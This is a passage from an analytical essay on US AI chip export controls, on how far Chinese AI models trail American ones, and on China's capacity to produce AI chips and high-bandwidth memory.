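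Physical inspections could begin at once if both governments agreed, but most of the less intrusive methods need years of work. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 hardware methods and found that those a treaty needs most, such as tamper-resistant counters on chips, are the least developed. He cites estimates of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for wide adoption. Methods begun in 2026 would therefore be widely adopted between about 2031 and 2034. Chipmaking is concentrated enough that a few governments could insist on such features, but Ansari expects that concentration to erode between about 2032 and 2036.

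### What the export controls add and what they damage

Export controls already provide part of the basis for an international agreement. They define which chips matter and, by keeping those chips in fewer countries, reduce the number of governments that would have to join. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, expect that methods for checking exports could also help monitor future international agreements. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes building on the controls with a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries that complied could buy advanced chips. He concedes that critics might call it unfair, as they do the nuclear treaty, for allowing some countries but not others to have a dangerous technology.

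The controls also make an agreement harder to reach. Chinese regulators have questioned Nvidia about "backdoors" in its chips, and they are unlikely to welcome an American location device whose first purpose was to enforce an embargo. Ansari warns that if one country controls such devices, buyers will see them as a threat to their sovereignty. If the controls speed up China's own chipmaking, more chips will come from factories that only Chinese officials can monitor.

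Smuggling does further harm by creating stocks of chips that their owners have strong reason to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international agreements and concluded that tracking new chips is workable, but finding hidden ones becomes impossible as sites get smaller. They cite the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner.

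Satellites reliably detect data centres above 10 megawatts, which is enough power for about 10,000 H100 chips. At 40% of peak speed, a hidden site of that size would take almost ten months to complete a training run of 10^26 operations. Ten such sites working together would take about one month. An agreement that ignored existing stocks of chips would therefore leave a large gap, even if inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory.

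### How supporters of denial reply

China's plan for an independent chip industry is older than the controls, but the controls can still bring it more money and customers. Supporters of denial cite the plan's age to argue that restraint would not persuade Beijing to stay dependent on foreign suppliers. That is a good argument against expecting the old trade to return if the controls were lifted.

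Those who favor using computing power against China also argue that a lead makes an agreement more likely. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024, much as Amodei has, that a country with a lead has room to be more cautious and can negotiate from strength. Rendall and his co-authors reply that this assumes both that China will accept falling behind without a fight and that an American government will want a safety regime once it is ahead. They see little sign that the Trump administration wants one.

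Nuclear history gives some support to each side. In 1946, when only the United States had the atomic bomb, it proposed international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union refused and tested its own bomb three years later. The two countries signed the first treaties limiting their nuclear missiles in 1972, when their forces were roughly equal. But the Soviet Union agreed to abolish intermediate-range missiles in 1987, after the United States had begun to deploy its own in Europe.

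The hardest objection to answer is that the United States could not verify whether China was showing restraint in return. If Washington lifted its controls, Beijing could read the new regulation the same day, but American officials still could not see what Chinese data centres were doing. In the simulation games, players often cheated on the few agreements they reached to slow AI development or share it. Scher and Thiergart also treat cheating as a substantial risk, which is why they want inspections.

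This is a strong argument against simply dropping the controls, as Beijing demands. It is a much weaker one against a verified agreement, because Washington could keep the controls until inspectors were at work and then allow more exports as China opened more data centres. The order matters because China could expel the inspectors overnight and keep the chips.

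## Does less computing power mean weaker models?

Chinese developers have far less computing power than American ones, yet by most measurements their best models trail by well under a year. Either computing power matters less to a model's quality than supporters of denial assume, or Chinese companies have found ways to make up part of the shortage.

### What developers use computing power for

The arithmetic needed to train a language model follows from two numbers:

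training operations ≈ 6 × N × D

D is the number of tokens, the short pieces of text the model trains on. N is the number of parameters the model uses to process each token. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model makes a prediction, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more operations.

Larger models trained on more text make better predictions, and researchers can forecast roughly how much better. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI described these "scaling laws" in 2020. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind revised them in 2022 after training more than 400 models. Part of a model's error is avoidable, meaning that a better model could remove it. If a developer divides C training operations between N and D in the best proportion, the DeepMind results imply that

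avoidable error ∝ C^−0.154

Under scaling laws, a developer with a tenth of the computing power has about 40% more avoidable error. Halving the error takes roughly 90 times as much computing power. More chips always help, but the returns shrink so quickly that a follower with a tenth of the leader's supply can stay fairly close. The laws apply to models built with the same methods on similar data, so a developer with better methods can still beat one with more chips.

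Developers need computing power for more than the final training run. Researchers first train many smaller models to compare designs and data, because a mistake in the large run can waste weeks. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that less than half of this went to the final training runs of its released models.

Reinforcement learning follows the main training run. The model attempts problems whose answers software can check, such as mathematics or programming tasks, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The model makes many attempts at each problem, and each attempt can run to thousands of tokens. DeepSeek wrote in December 2025 that this stage had used more than 10% as much computing power as the main run for its V3.2 model. The American company xAI indicated in July 2025 that Grok 4 had used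 about as much computing power for reinforcement learning as for the main run.

Developers also need chips to run the finished model, and agents have raised that need sharply. An agent reads files, runs programs and checks the results over many steps, and can process a million tokens on a single task.

### DeepSeek-V3 and the $5.6 million

The best-documented case of a Chinese developer doing well with few chips is DeepSeek-V3, which the company DeepSeek released in December 2024. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, a design called "mixture of experts". DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives

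6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

Epoch AI lists almost the same figure, 3.4 × 10^24. That is about a sixth of its estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI had released 21 months earlier.

DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, the chip that Nvidia had slowed down for China. On its cluster of 2,048 chips, this comes to 57 days. Each chip did about 330 trillion useful operations per second, a third of its peak at 16 bits. DeepSeek estimated the cost at about $5.6 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

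The technical report said this figure excluded earlier research and experiments. The figure also leaves out salaries, chip purchases and the cost of serving users. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei cited reports that DeepSeek had about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, worth around $1 billion. Nobody outside the company has confirmed that number. If it is right, the chips together could have done the final training run in about 56 hours, and the company used the rest of its chip time for other things.

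Many accounts give the $5.6 million as the cost of R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model of January 2025. It was the cost of V3, the model on which DeepSeek built R1. The company later put the additional training for R1 at $294,000. Grogan (2026) makes this mistake in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, citing R1 at a cost of "under $6 million" to argue that training large models gives a company no lasting advantage. Grogan also compares the figure with the $5–10 billion that Amodei had expected single training runs to cost by 2025 or 2026, but that forecast was for the largest runs in the world, not economical ones like V3's.

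### Had the controls failed, or not yet taken effect?

DeepSeek's R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on many reasoning tests, and Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of its market value on 27 January 2025. Many observers thought the controls had failed, because China had produced a model close to the best American ones after more than two years of restrictions, and a shortage of chips had apparently pushed its engineers to use them more efficiently. Jensen Huang of Nvidia called export controls "a failure" in May 2025, though he was talking mainly about lost sales and Chinese competitors.

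Amodei thought the controls had hardly been tested. DeepSeek had trained V3 on H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until late 2023, so the model showed what a good team could do with chips that the first rule had failed to cover. He also considered V3's low cost normal, because he estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of ability was falling about fourfold a year and that V3 was close to American models seven to ten months older.

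DeepSeek's statements support the view that it was short of chips. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". He estimated that the best Chinese developers needed up to four times as much computing power as the best foreign ones to get the same result. Less efficient model designs and training accounted for a factor of two, and less efficient use of data for another factor of two. In its December 2025 report on V3.2, DeepSeek wrote that the model had less knowledge of the world than leading closed models "due to fewer total training FLOPs", the number of computing operations used in training.

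Liang had reason to stress the shortage, since it made his results more impressive. But DeepSeek gained little by admitting a specific weakness in V3.2 and naming its cause, so that statement is better evidence.

The argument that controls take time to work was reasonable in early 2025, but it had weakened by late 2026, when the restrictions were four years old and Chinese developers were still close behind. A better defence of the controls is that supply was never as tight as the rules suggest, because Chinese companies bought H20s, smuggled better chips and rented others abroad. The record since 2022 therefore shows the effect of leaky controls and is weak evidence about what strict ones would do.

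### How far behind Chinese models are

Researchers measure the gap in months or in percentage points, and the two give quite different impressions.

Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index and looks for the earlier American model that matches each leading Chinese one. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an American government body, does something similar. For its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) drew on 16 sets of tests and 35 models, and treated the models like students sitting an exam. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, so that

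probability of solving the task = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

The statisticians choose the values that best fit all the results. They then plot the models by date and read off the delay. In July CAISI published its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), on a model from the Beijing company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu.

The percentages come from score comparisons. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports Stanford University's figure. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports a figure from the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence, which had put the average gap over the previous year at 10% to 15%. The most recent figure is in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state newspaper China Daily.

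| Date | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 to late 2025 | Best Chinese and American models on Epoch AI's index | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| April 2026 | Stanford, top models' scores | 2.7% |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, similar to GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| June 2026 | Bloomberg Intelligence, model scores | 6% |
| June 2026 | GLM-5.2, similar to GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
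| October 2026 | China Daily, top models' scores | About 3% |

A model can be half a year behind and score only a few per cent lower, because many tests have become too easy to separate the best models. On one set of mathematics problems, V4 scored 97% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On PortBench, in which a model must rewrite a program in another language, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Averaging many easy tests with a few hard ones therefore produces a small gap.

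In CAISI's overall ranking, GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 points and V4 scored 800. Each 400-point lead on this scale multiplies the odds of success by ten, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 14 times V4's. If V4 solved a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93% of the time.

The measured gap also depends on the choice of tests. DeepSeek's own published results put V4 only about two months behind. CAISI's estimate of eight months is more convincing because CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and included some that nobody outside had seen. GLM-5.2 showed a similar weakness on PortBench, one of those unseen tests. Its developer, Z.ai, had placed it between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding tests, but it scored 42% on PortBench, compared with 61% for Opus 4.8. Moonshot, another Chinese developer, released Kimi K3 in July 2026 with results on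 35 tests of its own choosing. K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026).

CAISI isn't neutral, since it belongs to the Commerce Department, which also writes the export rules. When its first evaluation of DeepSeek models came out, Howard Lutnick said it was clear that "American AI dominates", according to NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI. But Epoch AI, which is private, found a similar delay with its own method. It scored DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, at 144.6 points, about level with OpenAI's o4-mini, released that April. The uncertainty range for that score is six points wide. American models took about 14 months to go from 130 to 150, so six points represent roughly four months of progress, and the difference between a six-month and an eight-month gap is too small to treat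 as a trend.

Epoch AI also reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed closed ones by four months on average since January. Many of the best open models are Chinese, but this comparison does not directly measure the gap between China and the United States. The two CAISI evaluations do not cover models released after June, including several generations of American models.

### Chips, training runs and results

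Epoch AI also estimates how many operations went into some of the models it ranks:

| Model | Country | Release | Training operations | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | United States | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| DeepSeek-V3, updated version | China | March 2025 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 137 |
| Grok 4 | United States | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147 |
| gpt-oss-120b | United States | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10^24 | 140 |
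| GPT-5 | United States | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | China | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 145 |

Methods improve so quickly that a latecomer needs far less computing power to match an existing model than the original developer did. Two years after GPT-4, DeepSeek-V3 scored well above it with a sixth of the training compute. Four months after Grok 4, Kimi K2 Thinking came within two points of it with less than a hundredth of the compute, although Epoch AI calls its compute estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative.

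American developers can use the same methods. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took about as much compute as the Chinese models and scored in the same range, so the low compute figures don't prove that Chinese developers are unusually efficient. GPT-5 has the highest score in the table and took about 16 times as much compute as Kimi K2 Thinking. The table can't show how much of GPT-5's lead came from the extra compute, because the companies also differed in data, staff and methods.

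The two countries differ much more in total computing power than in their models. According to Epoch AI, the United States had about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI chip clusters in May 2025, and China had 15%. Later figures suggest a smaller share for China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025 (with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million), and that the middle figure would be about a third of China's total. That implies a total equivalent to about two million H100s, roughly a tenth of the approximately 20 million that Epoch AI estimates chipmakers had sold worldwide. Stanford's AI institute, HAI (2026), gives a world total of 17.1 million, which would make China's share 12%.

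According to Epoch AI, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. That share is based on who owns the chips, and some of them are outside the United States. Chinese companies rent some of them, so Chinese developers can use more computing power than the chips inside China provide.

Stanford HAI estimates that world AI computing power has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, if a country's models depended only on its total computing power, a country with a fifth of America's computing power would be about 16 months behind, and one with a tenth would be about 23 months behind. China's measured delay is closer to seven months. Part of the difference is due to the fact that most American chips do not train leading models. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than four million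 H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, and they used many of those to serve customers.

### Two studies that stop short of cause

Del Sozzo and colleagues collected data on 102 Nvidia data-centre chips, worked out which ones each American rule would have blocked, and compared the best exportable chip with the best chip overall. They found that H200 sales could cut the gap between the two from a factor of 23.6 to 3.54, a finding sometimes taken as a measure of how far the controls set China back. By the same method, the 2022 rule would also have left a gap of 3.54, because it allowed exports of the H800, which calculates as fast as the H200.

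The larger figure overstates the disadvantage in training because it appears to use the newest Blackwell chip's speed at 4-bit arithmetic, which suits running models better than training them. At 16 bits, the factor is about 15. The gap in performance per dollar was 5.16 with the H20 and 2.57 with the H200. All of these numbers are based on peak speeds and on the assumption that the controls work and no comparable foreign chips exist. The study shows how much better each permitted chip could have been, but it did not examine any AI models, so it does not show how the difference affected Chinese AI.

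Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) suspected that American restrictions made openly available models and software more valuable to Chinese developers. They tested this in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* using data from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. They counted how often people copied software projects into their own accounts during the five weeks before and after four American policy decisions, separating projects related to large language models from others.

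After the decisions, weekly copies of a language-model project rose by 0.143 among users the team classed as Chinese and by 0.012 among those classed as American. The Chinese increase amounts to one extra copy of an average project every seven weeks. The team also found that Chinese researchers, compared with American ones, published more papers after 2022 on compressing models and making them cheaper to train and run.

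The paper reports an association and does not claim to have proved a cause, and that caution is justified. It infers a user's country from the time of day, assigning the first 18 hours to China and the rest to the United States. GitHub's public records use Greenwich time, so the Chinese group probably includes most of the working day in India and Europe. One of the four decisions, the CHIPS Act of August 2022, mainly subsidised American factories. Another, the controls of December 2024, came less than four weeks before DeepSeek released V3, and a popular Chinese model would have attracted Chinese programmers with or without new restrictions. The comparison of research papers uses counts rather than shares, so it may partly reflect the overall growth of Chinese AI research.

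The study makes it plausible that the controls pushed Chinese developers towards open models. But it did not measure the gap between Chinese and American models, so it can't show whether the move to open models made up for the missing chips.

### Keeping up with fewer chips

Better methods are the most legitimate way to save computing power. DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design cut the work per token to about a twentieth of what a conventional model of the same size would need, and 8-bit arithmetic let its chips calculate faster. Careful selection of training text also helps. Stanford HAI cites OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an American open model that matches Grok 4 on several tests with almost 90 times fewer parameters. But when a method doubles what each chip can do, whoever has more chips gains more in total, and most of these methods are public, so the leader can use them too. They let a follower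 reach last year's level with less computing power, but they don't remove the leader's advantage.

A developer can also train its model on the answers of a more capable one, a method called distillation. The stronger model's developer has already done the experiments and reinforcement learning that made those answers good. Chinese companies depend on their American rivals most for distillation. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' output, partly to offset the chip controls.

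Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had found nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models that looked like distillation, and named Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai among the companies responsible. Moonshot had denied in July that Kimi K3 owed its performance to distillation and credited its own design. *路透：算力禁令加防蒸餾 中國AI模型延期* (陳, 2026) reports both statements. If each exchange averaged 2,000 tokens, the total would be about 0.4 trillion tokens, less than 3% of the text on which DeepSeek trained V3. If distillation helps as much as American companies believe, it must be because the models' answers are much better training material than ordinary text.

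Tests of hacking ability offer some indirect evidence that Chinese models are strongest at skills their developers can copy from American models. Kimi K3 did well on standard tests but was far behind American models at exploiting software flaws. The Decoder points out that Anthropic blocks advanced questions about this, so a company copying Claude's answers would collect few good examples. But CAISI based its estimate of K3's hacking ability on a single set of 41 tasks, and Moonshot may have put less effort into that skill.

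Open publication saves computing power by letting developers use the results of one another's experiments. When DeepSeek publishes a design that works, Moonshot and Z.ai don't have to test the ones that failed. Jin and colleagues found that programmers outside the original companies often improve open models. In every size class they examined, the best modified versions repeatedly matched or beat the official ones, though the advantage was smaller for large models. American companies can read the same papers and download the same models, so publication helps Chinese developers catch up with one another more than it helps them overtake anyone.

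### What they still lack

None of these methods provides the chips needed to serve many users. In February 2025, DeepSeek stopped selling credit to software developers for almost three weeks because its servers were overloaded. Agents would make the shortage worse. Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter for each token. If a million people had agents that each processed a million tokens a day on a model like V3, then every 45 days the agents would perform as many operations as the model's entire training required. Chips are also less efficient at generating text than at training models.

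Efficient models can make up for only part of a shortage of chips. CAISI compared the cost of using V4 with that of GPT-5.4 mini, the most economical American model of similar ability. V4 was cheaper on five of seven sets of tests, and the results ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. Halving the cost lets a company serve twice as many people with the same chips, but the two countries' supplies differ by far more than that.

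The shortage also seems to slow the pace of new models. Citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, Reuters reported on 26 November 2026 that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its computing power abroad (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026). KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) cites a report by The Information that Nvidia chips abroad had been decisive in developing Kimi K3. If Moonshot lost those chips, Kimi K4 might arrive in mid-2027 instead of around January. A six-month delay would nearly double the current lag if no other Chinese developer filled the gap.

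Z.ai is also late with GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion parameters. It had planned to release the model in November but may now need until the first quarter of 2027 or longer. The November limits on rented computing power took effect only on the 19th, so they can't have caused much of the delay before then. One of Reuters' sources blamed the delay partly on American safeguards against distillation. Meanwhile, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and said it performed like models three or four times that size.

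Both companies are looking for substitutes. 陳 reports that Moonshot has rented more capacity in Europe and plans to discuss training on Chinese chips. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) says the company has also begun to distil models from Google and Meta because those from OpenAI and Anthropic have become harder to copy. Forecasts from inside a company under pressure are uncertain, and a chip shortage is a convenient excuse for a late product. But Moonshot would have little reason to look for substitutes if having fewer chips made no difference.

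### What evidence would settle the question

The November rule should provide a better test than anything before it, because it takes more computing power from some companies than from others, at a known date. Moonshot trains on rented chips and prefers foreign suppliers, so it has much to lose. If during 2027 it falls behind Chinese rivals that have more chips at home, on tests that none of them has seen, the most likely reason will be the loss of computing power. Safeguards against distillation tightened at about the same time, which makes the cause harder to judge. Researchers would need to know how much each company had relied on American models' answers before and after these changes.

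A developer with a large cluster could measure the value of distillation by training several models with the same methods, giving only some of them a stronger model's answers, and measuring how much extra computing power the others needed to match them. The result would show how much distillation can make up for a shortage of chips. Chinese developers could also publish the total chip-hours behind a recent model, including experiments and reinforcement learning, because DeepSeek's widely cited figure for V3 covered only the final run.

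tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, want to know what would happen to the gap if American developers slowed down. They divide Chinese capability into what comes from domestic chips, talent and data and what comes from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and other routes. If most of the recent progress came from American models, Chinese developers would slow down as well once there was less to copy. If it came from their own methods and chips, they could catch up within months.

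The most useful number for judging the chip controls will be the gap between US and Chinese models on unseen tests over the next year or two. If the gap grows well beyond eight months while distillation stays about as hard as it is now, the case that computing power limits Chinese models will be much stronger. If the gap stays the same while China's share of the world's computing power falls, supporters of denying China access will have to argue mainly from the number of users and agents that Chinese companies can't serve.

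## Do the controls slow or speed China's own chip industry?

How long Chinese developers stay short of computing power depends largely on how many AI chips China can make. American restrictions on chipmaking machines and high-bandwidth memory make it harder for Chinese factories to produce them, but restrictions on finished chips give Chinese chipmakers customers who might otherwise buy from Nvidia. Supporters of the controls stress the first effect, while Nvidia and Beijing stress the second.

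Both can be real at once. In any year, Chinese companies deliver whichever is smaller, the number of domestic chips that customers want or the number that factories can make:

output = min(demand, capacity)

Withholding Nvidia's chips raises demand for Chinese ones, while withholding chipmaking machines and memory reduces China's capacity to make them. As long as demand exceeds capacity, extra demand raises prices instead of output. But Chinese chipmakers can spend the extra income on factories and designs, so a ban on Nvidia's chips may raise capacity some years later.

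Controls on chips and controls on chipmaking machines should therefore be judged separately. If a government blocks chip sales to China but allows machine sales, Chinese factories gain customers and can buy the equipment to supply them. Something like this happened in the first years of the controls. The United States restricted advanced chipmaking machines in October 2022, but Japan followed only in July 2023 and the Netherlands that September. Chinese factories bought what they still could, and China accounted for more than a third of the Dutch machine maker ASML's sales in 2024.

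Production capacity now seems to be what limits China's chip industry. TrendForce cites a Reuters report that the price of Huawei's Ascend 950PR chip rose from about 60,000 yuan at the start of 2026 to more than 80,000. The price of the older 910C rose from about 90,000 yuan to more than 110,000. Higher memory prices probably explain part of these increases, but Huawei could hardly have raised the price of the older chip so much if it had chips to spare.

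### What Huawei and Cambricon design

Huawei's 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, is weaker than its predecessor, the 910C. It has a total processing performance (TPP) of 8,000, about half that of an H100, while the 910C has roughly 12,000. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire took the decline as a sign that Chinese factories were struggling. He noted that TSMC had illicitly made nearly three million Ascend dies in 2023 and 2024, so the 910C is weak evidence of what China can produce alone. According to Epoch AI, Huawei obtained wafers from TSMC through a shell company.

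At 4-bit precision, Nvidia's B300 is nearly seven times as fast as Huawei's Ascend 950. Epoch AI assumes prices of $40,000 for the B300 and $20,000 for the 950DT, the version with fast memory. At those prices, Nvidia's chip would provide only about 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar and the same memory bandwidth per dollar. Huawei also links far more chips into one system than Nvidia does, up to 8,192 in its newest design, although congestion may slow data travelling between distant chips.

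Guaranteed demand probably helps Huawei most with software. Huawei's programming platform, CANN, is much less mature than Nvidia's CUDA. Epoch AI says DeepSeek could not complete a training run for its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, even with help from Huawei's engineers. More users will find more faults, and Huawei can fix them without improving its chip manufacturing. Epoch AI thinks this could narrow the gap with CUDA but sees only the beginnings of it so far.

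Cambricon, a smaller designer, aimed to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026, up from an expected 142,000 in 2025, according to Bloomberg's sources cited by Tom's Hardware. McGuire puts one of its main chips, the Siyuan 590, at 80% of an A100's performance. Half a million of those would provide about 2 billion TPP, equal to about 126,000 H100s. But Cambricon needs the same scarce wafers and memory as Huawei, according to Tom's Hardware, so growth at one company may limit growth at the other.

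ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) reports that Huawei's Eric Xu says Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China. This commercial gain supports the claim that the controls created an opening for Huawei, but it is weak evidence about production, since a company can take most of a market just because its main rival has left.

### Making processors without extreme ultraviolet light

Huawei depends mainly on SMIC for new processors. SMIC has no extreme ultraviolet machines because the Netherlands has never let ASML ship one to China. It uses older machines whose light has a wavelength of 193 nanometres instead of 13.5. These machines can't print the finest patterns in one exposure, so engineers split each of those patterns into several exposures that must line up almost perfectly. Each extra step takes time and can introduce defects.

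According to Epoch AI, SMIC's best mass-production process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's Rubin fits about 224 million. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep roughly this twofold advantage through 2030. SMIC also takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a packaged Ascend processor, while similar work at TSMC takes about three months, according to JP Morgan estimates cited by Tom's Hardware.

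Defects do most harm to large dies. If a wafer has D defects per square millimetre, scattered at random, the share of dies with area A that have none is

yield = e^(−A × D)

Epoch AI uses a Huawei phone processor of 137 square millimetres to illustrate how yields fall as dies get larger. If 70% of those processors worked, the same density of defects would leave only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies usable. The 70% is an assumption, since SMIC doesn't publish its yields.

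The formula helps explain why Huawei would make the 950, which is slower than the 910C. The 910C has two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, and the 950 has two of about 400. At the assumed defect density, a wafer yields about 14 good dies of the larger size or 50 of the smaller, so Huawei can get more than twice as much computing power from each wafer by making the slower chip.

### From wafers to computing power

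SMIC could make 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, by a conservative estimate in SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, and 80,000 in 2027. In its baseline scenario, Ascend chips would need at most 20,000 wafers a month, with the rest available for phones and other customers. Here is what a year's production at that rate would give:

| Step | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers | 20,000 a month for 12 months | 240,000 |
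| Ascend 950 dies | 143 fit on each wafer | 34 million |
| Good dies | 35% | 12 million |
| Finished chips | Two dies each; 80% survive packaging | 4.8 million |
| Computing power | 8,000 TPP per chip | 39 billion TPP |

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will produce 5.9 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 23 million H100s or about 363 billion TPP. Huawei's 4.8 million chips would thus provide about 11% as much computing power.

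Huawei won't make nearly that many, which suggests that the supply of wafers from SMIC is not the main limit on its output. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.1 million Ascend 950s in 2026, counting both versions, plus older chips. If only 50% of the small phone processors worked, the same calculation would still give 1.8 million chips.

### The shortage of memory

The missing part is high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks before the December 2024 controls took effect, and Epoch AI expects that supply to run out in 2026. The main domestic producer is CXMT, a Hefei company that mass-produces ordinary memory.

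In *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, Wang, Xie and Patel (June 2026) expected CXMT to reach 350,000 wafers a month by the end of the year, close to Micron's 385,000. But they thought only about 30,000 would go to HBM, up from 5,000 a year earlier. They based this partly on the company's filings, but their yields are modelling assumptions. They assumed that 35% of the individual memory dies work and that 70% of the output survives stacking and packaging, for an overall yield of about 25%.

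American controls are only part of what limits CXMT's production of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is used in AI chips. Memory prices have soared, and CXMT earns more from ordinary memory, which also yields over three times as much capacity per wafer as HBM. The company's plans for the money from its share listing don't mention HBM. Wang and colleagues still expect it to devote 100,000 wafers a month to HBM by the end of 2028, partly because Beijing may push it to give AI memory priority.

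The newest reports show progress but continued scarcity. TrendForce reports that CXMT has begun small-scale production of HBM3E, the generation of memory used in Nvidia's H200, and plans to expand it in 2027. But no Chinese maker had HBM in volume by late November, according to *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026).

Huawei said in September that its next processor, the Ascend 960DT, would be ready in early 2027 (Ma 2026, *China's chip push gains momentum*), three quarters ahead of schedule. In early December it asked prospective customers to find their own high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for it (Peddie 2026, *Huawei claims it has designed its way around HBM*). Huawei expects to finish the processor early but can't supply the HBM, which the 2024 rule restricts.

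Epoch AI estimates Huawei's output by adding up how many chips each source of memory could support. The last column shows those chips in H100 equivalents, based on their speeds.

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Source of memory | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Slower, ordinary memory, probably Chinese | 380,000 |
| 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 340,000 |
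| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 120,000 |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 40,000 |

The total is 1.5 million chips, or 880,000 H100 equivalents. That is less than 4% of Nvidia's output, and at most 6% within Epoch AI's uncertainty range. More than two-fifths of Huawei's computing power would rely on foreign memory. Epoch AI calls its smuggling figure speculative because it infers the quantity from unusual revenue at two distributors.

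Other estimates use different methods but reach similar shares:

| Estimate of Huawei's 2026 output | Method | Share of Nvidia's computing power |
|---|---|---|
| McGuire, middle case: 1 million chips | Starts from the higher public estimates for 2025 | Under 3%, falling to 1% in 2027 |
| McGuire, high case: 2 million chips | Doubles the middle case | About 4% |
| Epoch AI: 1.5 million chips | Adds up memory supplies | Under 4% |

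McGuire argues for strict controls, but the assumptions in his high case worked against that conclusion, and Epoch AI's later work supports the general picture. Forecasts of the number of chips have been much less reliable. In June 2025 the Commerce Department said China would make 200,000 AI chips that year, but Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei alone made 800,000. Foreign dies and memory explain much of the difference, so the department underestimated both how much China had acquired abroad and how much it could assemble.

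Epoch AI's 2026 total for Chinese output is also about twice the output assumed in the usual estimates of how much H200 sales would add to China's supply. If Epoch AI's total is right, a million H200s would roughly double China's new supply instead of tripling it.

Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei used only Chinese HBM, its output would reach about a million H100 equivalents in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's. Huawei's total production may be higher, since the estimate leaves out chips with ordinary memory, which make up over 40% of its computing power in 2026. Huawei's published plans don't include more such chips, but the company could change them. Even in an optimistic case for 2030, with 18 times as many Chinese wafers going to HBM as at the end of 2026, Epoch AI expects 12 to 18 million H100 equivalents, well below Nvidia's 2026 output.

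### What China was building before October 2022

The controls did not cause everything that followed them, because the Chinese state was already backing its chip industry. China's state chip fund raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014 and 204 billion in 2019. *Made in China 2025*, an industrial plan published in 2015, set targets for domestic suppliers to provide 40% of core components and materials by 2020 and 70% by 2025. Hefei's state investors paid for 80% of the first phase of the project that became CXMT in 2016, and public backers kept funding it through nearly a decade of losses.

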